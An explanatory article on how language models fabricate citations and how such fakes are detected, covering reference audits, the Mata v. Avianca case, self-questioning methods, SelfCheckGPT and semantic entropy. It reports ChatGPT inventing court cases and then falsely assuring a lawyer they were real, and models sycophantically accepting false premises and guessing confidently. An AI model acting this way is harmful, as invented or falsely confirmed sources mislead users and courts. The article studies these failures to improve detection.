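# How language models check their own citations and claims

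## What there is to check, and what a model has to check it with

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cite books, articles and court decisions that do not exist. These citations are called fabricated references, and they are one kind of hallucination, the term researchers use for any plausible falsehood a model produces. People who get references from a chatbot often ask the same chatbot, or another one, to confirm them. Some simply ask whether a paper is real. Others ask the same question several times and compare the answers, have the model write test questions about its own draft, or connect it to a database or search engine. These methods differ considerably in what they catch, depending largely on whether they use information beyond what the model learned in training.

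### Why an invented citation looks right

A language model is a probability distribution over text, fitted in training to a very large body of writing. It produces text piece by piece, drawing each new piece according to how likely it is after everything before it. Citations hardly vary in form (surnames, a year, a title, a journal, some page numbers), so a model trained on millions of reference lists can reproduce that form without error, with surnames common in the field and a title made from the field's usual vocabulary. But no pattern implies which surnames belong with which title, so a model that did not learn the pairing in training cannot work it out.

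Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, and their standard example is a birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and year.

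"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links a model's error rate on facts to how often those facts appear in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The model has no information about the unseen birthdays, but it gives an answer anyway because it has learned to imitate text in which people state birthdays confidently.

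Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to rank their models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

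The resulting fakes can fool specialists. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of biomedical references published in *The Lancet*. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language interview, he said that the fakes carry the names of real, well-known researchers, fit the topic and have believable dates. A chatbot that was helping to polish a commentary inserted a fake reference, which Topaz missed when he went through the whole list and a journal editor later questioned. Other fakes credit researchers who don't exist. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that invented names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen keep turning up in the academic record. The repetition is about what one would expect, since a program that picks likely names will keep picking the same ones.

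### Existence, details, support

There are three separate things to ask about a citation: does the work exist, are its details right, and does it support the claim?

A wrong author, year, venue or identifier in a citation to a real work is a metadata error. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave 104 vague descriptions of real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude and had it produce full bibliography entries. With only web search to help it, the agent put wrong values into 6.7% of the entries on average. It changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, and it made up page numbers when it could not find the real ones. These are small fabrications that replace the true name or number with a likelier one, though a reader could still find the paper.

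Support is harder to judge because a reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the claim. Suppose an essay states that language models are bound to invent references, and cites Kalai and Vempala (2023), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The paper exists, its authors, year and title are given correctly, and the title seems to support the claim. But Kalai and Vempala's result concerns facts that tend to appear only once in the training data. They write in the abstract that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear more often, such as references to articles and books. Only a support check, which compares the claim with the content of the source, would catch this error.

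(Their argument also means that rarity cannot explain every fabricated reference. Where a model garbles the literature on a much-cited subject, the likelier causes are a model too weak to retain what it met in training, or the habit of guessing.)

Such failures seem common. According to the preprint *What do LLMs know about journal articles*, the references that models supply on medical subjects usually do not fully support the essay that cites them.

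### How many fabricated references there are

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked only whether cited works exist. They audited 111 million references across many disciplines, drawn from 2.5 million papers in the preprint and working-paper repositories arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They searched for every title in an index built from two large scholarly catalogues, used a language model to remove strings that were not academic references, and looked up what was left in Google Scholar. Because some real works always fail to match, they used the unmatched rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the increase above it.

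By August 2025 that excess had reached 1.91% of references on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. Assuming the trend held until December, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, though their method does not identify which references are fake. They regard the figure as a lower bound because they matched only titles and allowed for misspellings. It also excludes real papers cited for things they do not say, which the team considers more prevalent and harder to detect.

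Invented references usually appear one or two at a time in a long, otherwise real list. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some, but no more than a tenth, of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1 points. Author names are a poor guide to which references are invented. Authors named in hallucinated references were 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher's profile, but those who did match had published more than authors named in comparable real citations. Editors and moderators miss most invented references. An estimated 79% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past moderation, and 85% of those in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

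Topaz's audit of about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central found roughly 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% of references, at about 51 references a paper, comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times Topaz's 2026 rate for the same archive. The teams used different measures. Topaz's tried to classify individual references, using a procedure designed to avoid false alarms and human reviewers to validate the results, while Zhao and colleagues measured a statistical excess. Even so, the gap is large, and the direction of the trend is much better established than its level. Neither audit proves that chatbots caused the rise. Topaz also points to paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, as a contributor, though Zhao and colleagues do find more unmatched references in papers whose prose shows signs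 of AI use.

Newer models fabricate fewer citations. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report that fabricated citations are now rare, although some models still produce them. Published papers reflect this change late, because Topaz estimates that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication. The papers in both audits predate the newest of these models, so the counts could still fall.

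### Measuring a checker

The share of items that are bad before anyone checks them is the base rate, and it varies enormously with the setting. In ordinary arXiv papers it is a fraction of a percent. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that asked chatbots to supply references, it ran from 19.9% to 91.4%. The other measures are easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that a checker goes through 200 references, 40 of them fabricated:

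| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 144 | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of references that are fabricated, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags, 16 out of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 30 out of 46, or about 65%, and it would drop steeply on a list with few fakes. Accuracy is a bad summary because this checker classifies 87% of the references correctly, but one that never flagged anything would still get 80%.

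Many checkers give each reference a suspicion score and let the user choose the cutoff. For these, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine reference. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three genuine references score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the proportion of references that are fake, so it is useful for comparing methods but a weak guide to how many false alarms a user will see.

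### Memory and outside records

In an unaided check, the model uses only what it learned in training. In a lookup-based check, the model or another program consults an outside source, such as a bibliographic database or a web search.

Outside records are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their own audit accepted a title as valid if several papers cited it consistently, so a fabrication that enough authors had copied would have passed. A good record still adds information that the model lacks. When Szeider gave the agent access to DBLP, a computer science bibliography, the wrong values disappeared from its entries.

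The easiest way to check a citation is to ask the model again, and people do. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. Without outside sources, the second answer comes from the same trained model as the first and adds no information. A genuine paper from after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is also as unfamiliar to the model as a fake.

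Kalai and colleagues offer one formal reason to expect something. Producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging one, because it involves an implicit judgement on every candidate. They imagine a test set, half of it true statements and half plausible false ones picked at random, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. For a model fresh from pretraining they prove that

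error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. With birthdays there are hundreds of wrong answers for each right one, so the subtracted terms are nearly zero. A model that gets 40% of its answers wrong would then misjudge at most about 20% of the test set.

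This result is less encouraging for citations, because the false statements in that test are random. The fakes a user needs to catch are ones the model produced itself, and it will tend to rate those as likely. A chatbot's yes or no also doesn't directly reflect its probabilities, especially after further training that rewarded confident answers.

The birthday experiment suggests that a model can also check a claim by answering the same question several times and comparing the answers. Each of DeepSeek-V3's three dates looked like an answer on its own, but the differences among them showed that the model was guessing, though not what the true date was. This works because guesses vary. It can miss a falsehood that the model learned from its training data, since the model may repeat it every time. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers often train models on the open-access collections where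 the team found the fabricated references, so later models may consistently repeat some of today's fabrications.

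## Asking the model whether a reference exists

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, so his lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for precedents in Mata's favour. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, and he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. ChatGPT then made up cases in response to requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases".

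One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and in the Federal Reporter, which prints federal appeals court decisions. By Schwartz's account, it told him that Varghese "does indeed exist".

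Schwartz gave the court conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real. In an affidavit of 25 May 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before he relied on the cases in court. On 6 June he declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May, when he himself already suspected that the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the change as a sign of bad faith and ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000. If the June account is true, ChatGPT's false answer that the case was real misled nobody, since the invented cases had been in the court file for two months.

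When the court demanded copies of the cases, Schwartz gathered excerpts from the invented opinions that ChatGPT had also supplied. They look like court opinions, with docket numbers and the names of real judges, but their contents are incoherent. Varghese starts as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board in Bangkok. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another invented case, cites itself as a precedent. Asking a model for the text of a doubtful source is therefore no safer than asking whether the source is real, because the model can invent the text as well as the citation.

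Looking up Varghese showed that the case did not exist. The page number cited for it falls inside a different decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no one named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. Schwartz had searched for the case and failed to find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or just hard to obtain.

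### The tendency to say yes

A model that says a fake case is real may say the same of every case, so it needs to be asked about real cases too. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models of the time about both. They sampled 5,000 real decisions from each of three levels of the American federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). They gave the model each case's name, citation and year and asked whether the case was real, allowing only "yes" or "no". They then asked the same question about invented cases with plausible party names and a citation in the right series for the court, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong, 656 F.3d 262*. The ranges below cover the three levels of court.

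| Model | Real cases it called fake | Invented cases it called real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1–0.4% | 66–97% |
| PaLM 2 | 1.6–5.4% | 17–71% |
| GPT-4 | 17–24% | 0–7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 16–30% | 0% |

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when Schwartz used it, almost always answered yes when asked whether a case existed. A test using only real cases would have shown more than 99% accuracy. But the model detected 34% of fabricated Supreme Court cases, its best result, and 3% of fabricated district court cases.

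Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 are biased the other way, toward denying that any case exists. Their results support a milder conclusion, at least for GPT-4. It affirmed about four in five of the real cases and at most one in fifteen of the invented ones, so its answers were informative even though it rejected many real cases. Llama 2 did about as well when asked the question without examples. But when the team put three worked examples (two real cases and one fake) before the question, Llama 2 denied the existence of all 15,000 real cases. The same examples made GPT-4 more willing to accept real ones. A model's yes or no can therefore depend heavily on how the user words the prompt.

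All the models except Llama 2, which accepted no fakes, accepted invented cases more often the lower the court. GPT-4 accepted none of the invented Supreme Court cases, 3% of the appeals cases and 7% of the district court cases. A likely reason is that Supreme Court decisions are few and widely discussed, so an unfamiliar one stands out, whereas a model will not have retained most real district court decisions either. The same would hold for papers in a small field.

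The test was probably also too easy, because the researchers wrote the fakes, whereas ChatGPT had generated the cases Schwartz asked it about.

Several things probably make a model more likely to say yes. Nearly every case or article mentioned in ordinary text is real, so text containing a properly formatted citation usually treats it as real. Chatbots also tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Dahl and colleagues tested something similar by asking what a named judge had argued in dissent, in cases where that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 supplied an argument in 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals cases. When they asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it has never overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time. It was much less critical of these false premises than of the invented cases, almost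 all of which it rejected when the question put their existence in doubt. Schwartz's phrase "the other cases you provided" also suggests that he asked his question in the conversation that had produced them, in which case ChatGPT's earlier claims were part of its input.

Even if a model usually says yes, asking it can be useful as long as it says yes less often about fake references. Suppose it says yes 99% of the time about a genuine reference and 70% of the time about a fake. Asking once will usually produce a yes in both cases. Asking ten times, in separate conversations, will produce ten yeses for about 90% of the genuine references (0.99^10) and about 3% of the fakes (0.7^10). Repetition can't help where the two rates are nearly equal, as they were for GPT-3.5 on district court cases.

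### How well a model can rate its own answers

Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, working at the AI company Anthropic with full access to the models. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)" and called it P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

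Answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general, and the gap grew with the size of the model. But P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt held no examples. (A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%.) Without examples, typical scores were close to 50%. Adding up to twenty examples with the correct verdicts to the prompt improved the calibration but did much less to improve the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

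Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. The same models were well calibrated on true-or-false questions built from the answer options of existing tests. They tended to rate their own answers as plausible, and models of every size were better at sorting correct from incorrect answers when the answers came from smaller models than when they came from larger ones. A chatbot that is asked to confirm its own references is also judging its own answers.

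Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking it about a single answer helped a good deal when the answers were short. In one example, a model that has to judge "James Monroe" as the third president of the United States is first shown its other attempts, which were Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. It can then compare Monroe with them.

Two smaller results from Kadavath and colleagues bear on chatbots. When they replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A fabricated reference poses a similar problem, since the right answer is that nothing fits. The team also tested a model trained further on human preferences, as chatbots are. Its probabilities were badly off, and flattening them by a fixed amount largely corrected them, but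 someone using a chat window can't make that adjustment.

Finally, the team trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. For trivia, this gave an AUC of 0.86. With this training on trivia alone, a model reached 0.61 on the last-word task, not far above chance, compared with 0.85 when the training also included that task. So a model contains usable information about the limits of what it learned, but extracting it took special training, which carried over only partly to new kinds of question. None of these tasks involved references.

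### Direct and indirect questions

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied the same idea to references, using only questions that an ordinary user could ask a model. They drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models for the titles of five existing works on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model.

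To label the titles, they searched Bing for each one in quotation marks. They counted a title as hallucinated if the search returned nothing and as grounded otherwise. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand; one agreed with Bing on all of them and the other three on 99. By "grounded" the team meant that a title had a basis in the training data. They could not inspect that data, so they checked whether the title was on the web instead. For titles the two nearly always match, because publishers want people to find what they publish.

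GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, invented 66.2%, and the smaller versions and the older GPT-3 invented 68% to 77%. These models date from 2022 and 2023. They had to list five titles for each topic, with no option to list fewer, and some topics were as narrow as a single type of network protocol.

Agrawal and colleagues then had each model check its own titles with two kinds of question. A direct question asks whether the reference is real, and they tried three wordings of it. The simplest asked only whether the reference exists. Another told the model that a language model or assistant had generated the reference, to make doubt seem reasonable. The longest added other references for comparison, following Kadavath and colleagues. Agrawal's team asked each question ten times, with the randomness of the answers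 increased, and used the share of answers containing "yes" as the score.

An indirect question asks for a detail, here the authors, without raising the matter of existence. The team borrowed the idea from police interviewing, where investigators question witnesses separately and ask each to describe what the suspect was holding, instead of asking whether it was a gun. The procedure for a title has three steps:

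1. Ask for the authors in three separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another.
2. Give the resulting lists to the same model in pairs and have it estimate, from 0 to 100%, how far the names overlap. A reply that isn't a list of authors counts as zero.
3. Average the estimates. High agreement suggests a genuine reference and low agreement a fabricated one.

The team used a model to compare the author lists because simple text matching handled variant spellings and initials badly. Their example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". In one session the model listed the authors as Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein, and in another as Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The two lists share no names, although the model answered yes when asked directly whether the reference exists.

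A little arithmetic shows why the authors can give away more than a yes. Treat each answer as a random draw from the author lists that the model might produce, and let pᵢ be the chance of list i. Two independent answers then match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

When a model is asked twice who wrote a well-known paper, one list of names has a probability of perhaps 0.95, and the two answers match about 90% of the time. For a fake paper with ten equally likely lists, they match 10% of the time. A yes-or-no question about whether the paper exists has only two possible answers, and a model that leans towards yes will repeat it for fake and genuine papers alike. Asking who wrote the paper also makes a model's readiness to accept a false premise useful, because a model that goes along with the question has to produce names that can be compared.

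For GPT-4, the plain direct question and the indirect question worked about equally well, with AUCs of 0.887 and 0.878. For ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the indirect question did better than any of the direct ones and left fewer fabricated references among the same number kept. Neither kind of question worked well on the smallest models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worst. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model, which suggests that the two kinds of question fail on partly different titles.

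Agrawal and colleagues also list the indirect scores of 30 hallucinated and 30 grounded titles, picked at random, for each of two models. The results at two cutoffs come from counting these scores.

| Titles from | Flag the title if | Fakes flagged | Genuine titles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | the author lists never overlap | 26 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | the average overlap is under 50% | 27 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
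| ChatGPT | the author lists never overlap | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | the average overlap is under 50% | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The samples are small, so the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more. Even so, the strict rule did well on GPT-4's titles. If it performed the same way on all 1,000, it would remove about 406 of the 468 fakes along with 35 genuine works. The share of fakes among the remaining titles would fall from 47% to about 11%, without consulting any source outside the model.

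The labels contain some errors too. One GPT-4 reference labeled fake is "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", but the team's manual search found a work with exactly that title. The reference scored zero on the indirect question, so this apparently correct flag is probably a false alarm.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that if questioning a model can often reveal that it has no authors for a title it invented, then the model already contains the necessary information, and hallucination is at least partly a fault in how the program generates text. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that training rewards guessing. Agrawal and colleagues describe their own method as "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" as a practical tool. Their experiments cost $412 in total, most of it for querying models.

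### When an invented title sounds right

The indirect question fails when the model gives the same wrong authors every time. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, which resembles a real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research* by Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman. In all three sessions, GPT-4 attributed the invented book to Hillier and Lieberman. The answers overlapped completely, so the fake received the same score as a well-known real book would. In the formula above, the similar title pushed the probability of one author list close to 1.

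For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, GPT-4 named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two sessions out of three. Only one of the three pairs of answers matches, so the score would be about a third, and the reference would be flagged under the looser rule in the table but not under the strict one. The random samples also contained fakes that resembled real titles. One of the 30 GPT-4 fakes scored a perfect 1, and it was a slight variation on the title of a real book about a method called 4EM. ChatGPT's sample also had one such fake, which was the real title *Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries* with an invented subtitle.

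This is a serious weakness because many hallucinated titles combine pieces of several real ones, as Agrawal and colleagues noticed. For example, "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" could come from one real title about grid computing and another about access control in the cloud.

The closer such a title is to a real one, the harder it is to classify the error. A reference to *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* by Hillier and Lieberman might count as a fabricated reference or as a metadata error, a real book with the wrong title. A reader who searched for it would quickly find the textbook. But GPT-4 also gave largely consistent authors (a score of 0.78) for "Digital Decisions: The Intersection of e-Government and American Federalism", for which the team found no close match.

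Direct questions also work less well when an invented title is plausible. Agrawal and colleagues found that they tended to miss invented surveys and book chapters, where the title is little more than the name of a topic. Nearly every topic in computer science has a survey, so a model can reasonably answer yes even if it has no memory of the one it is asked about.

The check can also wrongly reject genuine works because the model never retained their authors. GPT-4 produced the title of a real paper, "Deep Learning for Computer Vision: A Brief Review", but its three attempts to name the authors scored only 0.08. ChatGPT's author lists for eight of its 30 genuine titles had no overlap. A model can evidently learn that a title exists without learning who wrote it. Agrawal and colleagues consider these errors less harmful, since the user loses a real reference but does not cite a fake one.

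The choice of which detail to ask about also matters. Dahl and colleagues asked four models which court had decided each of a set of real cases. All four were almost always right about Supreme Court cases, because the citation names the *U.S. Reports*, which publishes only Supreme Court decisions. A model would presumably answer "the Supreme Court" just as consistently for an invented case with that kind of citation, so consistent answers would not show that the case exists.

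Asking who wrote the majority opinion is closer to the question Agrawal and colleagues used, but GPT-4 named the wrong judge for 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and more than 90% of those from the lower courts. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean. Asking about judges would therefore raise doubts about many genuine cases, and a model that keeps giving the same name could make an invented case look consistent. A good detail to ask about is one that the title doesn't imply and that the model is likely to have learned if the work was in its training data. Author names for computer science books meet that condition better than judges' names for old court cases.

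Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or venue. But they note that a paper may appear as a preprint, at a workshop and in a journal, in different years, so correct answers could differ.

### Newer models

The experiments of 2022 to 2024 tested older models, and their figures don't transfer to current chatbots. Some things should have improved, because models got better at judging their own answers as they grew, both in Kadavath and colleagues' tests and in those of Agrawal and colleagues, and a model that has retained more real titles has a better basis for noticing an unfamiliar one. But stronger models also produce more convincing errors, which models of all sizes found harder to tell from correct answers. Later training also changes the bias towards yes or no in ways nobody can predict from the older results. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company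 within about a year of each other and erred in opposite directions.

Researchers still use the direct question, in a more elaborate form. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, gives GPT-5.1, Claude and other models a full bibliography entry and asks whether it is valid or hallucinated. The prompt suggests things to consider, such as whether the authors are real researchers in the field and whether the journal or conference is real. It also lists kinds of error to watch for, including real papers listed under the wrong authors and titles that combine fragments of several works. This task is harder than the one Agrawal and colleagues set, because it covers metadata errors as well as fabricated references. However, a fake that pairs well-known authors with a leading conference passes the suggested checks on authors and venue.

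The share of citations that models invent varies more than it did in 2023. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models generate 375,440 citations across 40 areas of computer science. Between 14% and 95% were invented, depending on the model. They counted a citation as invented if its title was less than about 90% similar to any title they could find in databases or on the web. Only 0.4% of citations from real papers fell below that threshold, so few of the citations they counted as invented will be real.

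In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, to cite sources from memory for 144 claims. They could confirm fewer than half of each model's citations, and the rate fell most when the prompt restricted the years of publication. Many of the rest were unresolved, though a check of 100 citations suggested that a substantial share of the unresolved ones were fabricated. Queen and Zou found that the newest models rarely fabricate citations, but they used different models and prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they mean that a person checking references today may find anything from a few fakes to a mostly invented list.

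Researchers who need a reliable verdict don't rely on a model's memory. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) checks generated references against the open catalogue OpenAlex and passes the doubtful ones to GPT-5.4-mini with web search. The stated reason is that a judge working from memory could repeat the errors under study. Agrawal and colleagues likewise used a search engine to label their titles in 2023, and they acknowledged that anyone who only wanted to catch fake references would do better to look them up in a publication index.

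## Comparing several answers from the same model

The indirect question about authors is one case of a more general check, which compares a model's repeated answers to any question. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why agreement should be evidence of truth. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that saw Messi's name many times in training gives "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model may write a different one each time. Facts the model learned should therefore recur across samples, while invented details should vary. Sampling consistency is the degree to which a model's repeated answers agree.

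This check works only if the model's answers can vary, which depends on a setting called temperature. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next piece of text, so it repeats itself whether or not it learned the answer. Researchers usually sample at 0.7 or 1. At 1, the model draws each piece in proportion to its probability.

### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

SelfCheckGPT applies the idea to whole passages. It needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial chatbots whose probabilities are hidden from users, and it has four steps:

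1. The model writes the main answer at temperature 0.
2. The model answers the same prompt N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the N samples and gives a score near 0 if the sample supports the sentence and near 1 if it doesn't.
4. The program averages the N scores for each sentence. If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.75. The average over all sentences is the score of the passage.

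Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison in step 3. One has a language model judge whether a single sample supports the sentence. Another uses a smaller model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text implies or contradicts another. A third turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to a different answer from the main passage. A fourth uses BERTScore to measure how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. The fifth, which needs the least compute, only counts words. It finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples, since a name or date that few samples contain is probably invented.

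To test these, the team had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. They found that 27% were accurate, 33% contained an error and 40% were wholly invented. The team reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. Unlike the AUC, this measure depends on how common the target sentences are. Because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, guessing scores 0.73 at finding them and 0.27 at finding the accurate ones.

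| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores of whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities (average) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Rarest word | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| NLI | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Asking a language model | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

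The two best versions clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities, which ChatGPT users could not see. ChatGPT made the comparisons in the last row, but GPT-3 did almost as well when it judged its own passages.

Manakul and colleagues also measured what an outside source adds. They replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article and repeated the comparisons. With a language model as the judge, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The gain was larger on a harder task, picking out the wholly invented sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely. Guessing scores 0.30 on this task, while the samples scored 0.53 and the Wikipedia paragraph 0.65. One paragraph of real text was therefore more useful than 20 further answers from the model, at least when the judge was good. BERTScore and question answering did about equally well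 with either source, and the word-counting version did much worse with the Wikipedia paragraph, because a single paragraph contains too few words to count.

### Semantic entropy

Counting words or comparing strings runs into the problem that a model can phrase one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but agree as answers to a question about the capital of France. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed a measure that ignores such differences in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They called it semantic entropy, and it measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. The calculation takes three steps:

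1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. An NLI model or a chatbot makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group C to get P(C), and compute

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The sum runs over all the groups. Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can use the share of samples in each group instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that this works about as well.

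Suppose that someone asks a model ten times who wrote a certain paper.

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name the same authors | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Six name one set of authors, two another, two a third | 0.306 + 0.322 + 0.322 | 0.95 |
| All name different authors | ln 10 | 2.30 |

The entropy is in nats because it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Its maximum is 2.30 for ten samples and grows with the number of samples, so a cutoff chosen for ten answers doesn't carry over to twenty.

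Semantic entropy scores a model's answers to a question, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement. This difference matters when checking an existing citation. Suppose a citation credits a real paper to Smith, but the model names Jones all ten times it is asked who wrote the paper. The entropy of the ten answers is 0, which suggests no problem, and adding "Smith" as an eleventh answer raises it only to 0.30. SelfCheckGPT would give "Smith wrote this paper" the worst possible score, because none of the samples supports it. To catch a metadata error, a checker has to compare the answers with the citation as well as with each other.

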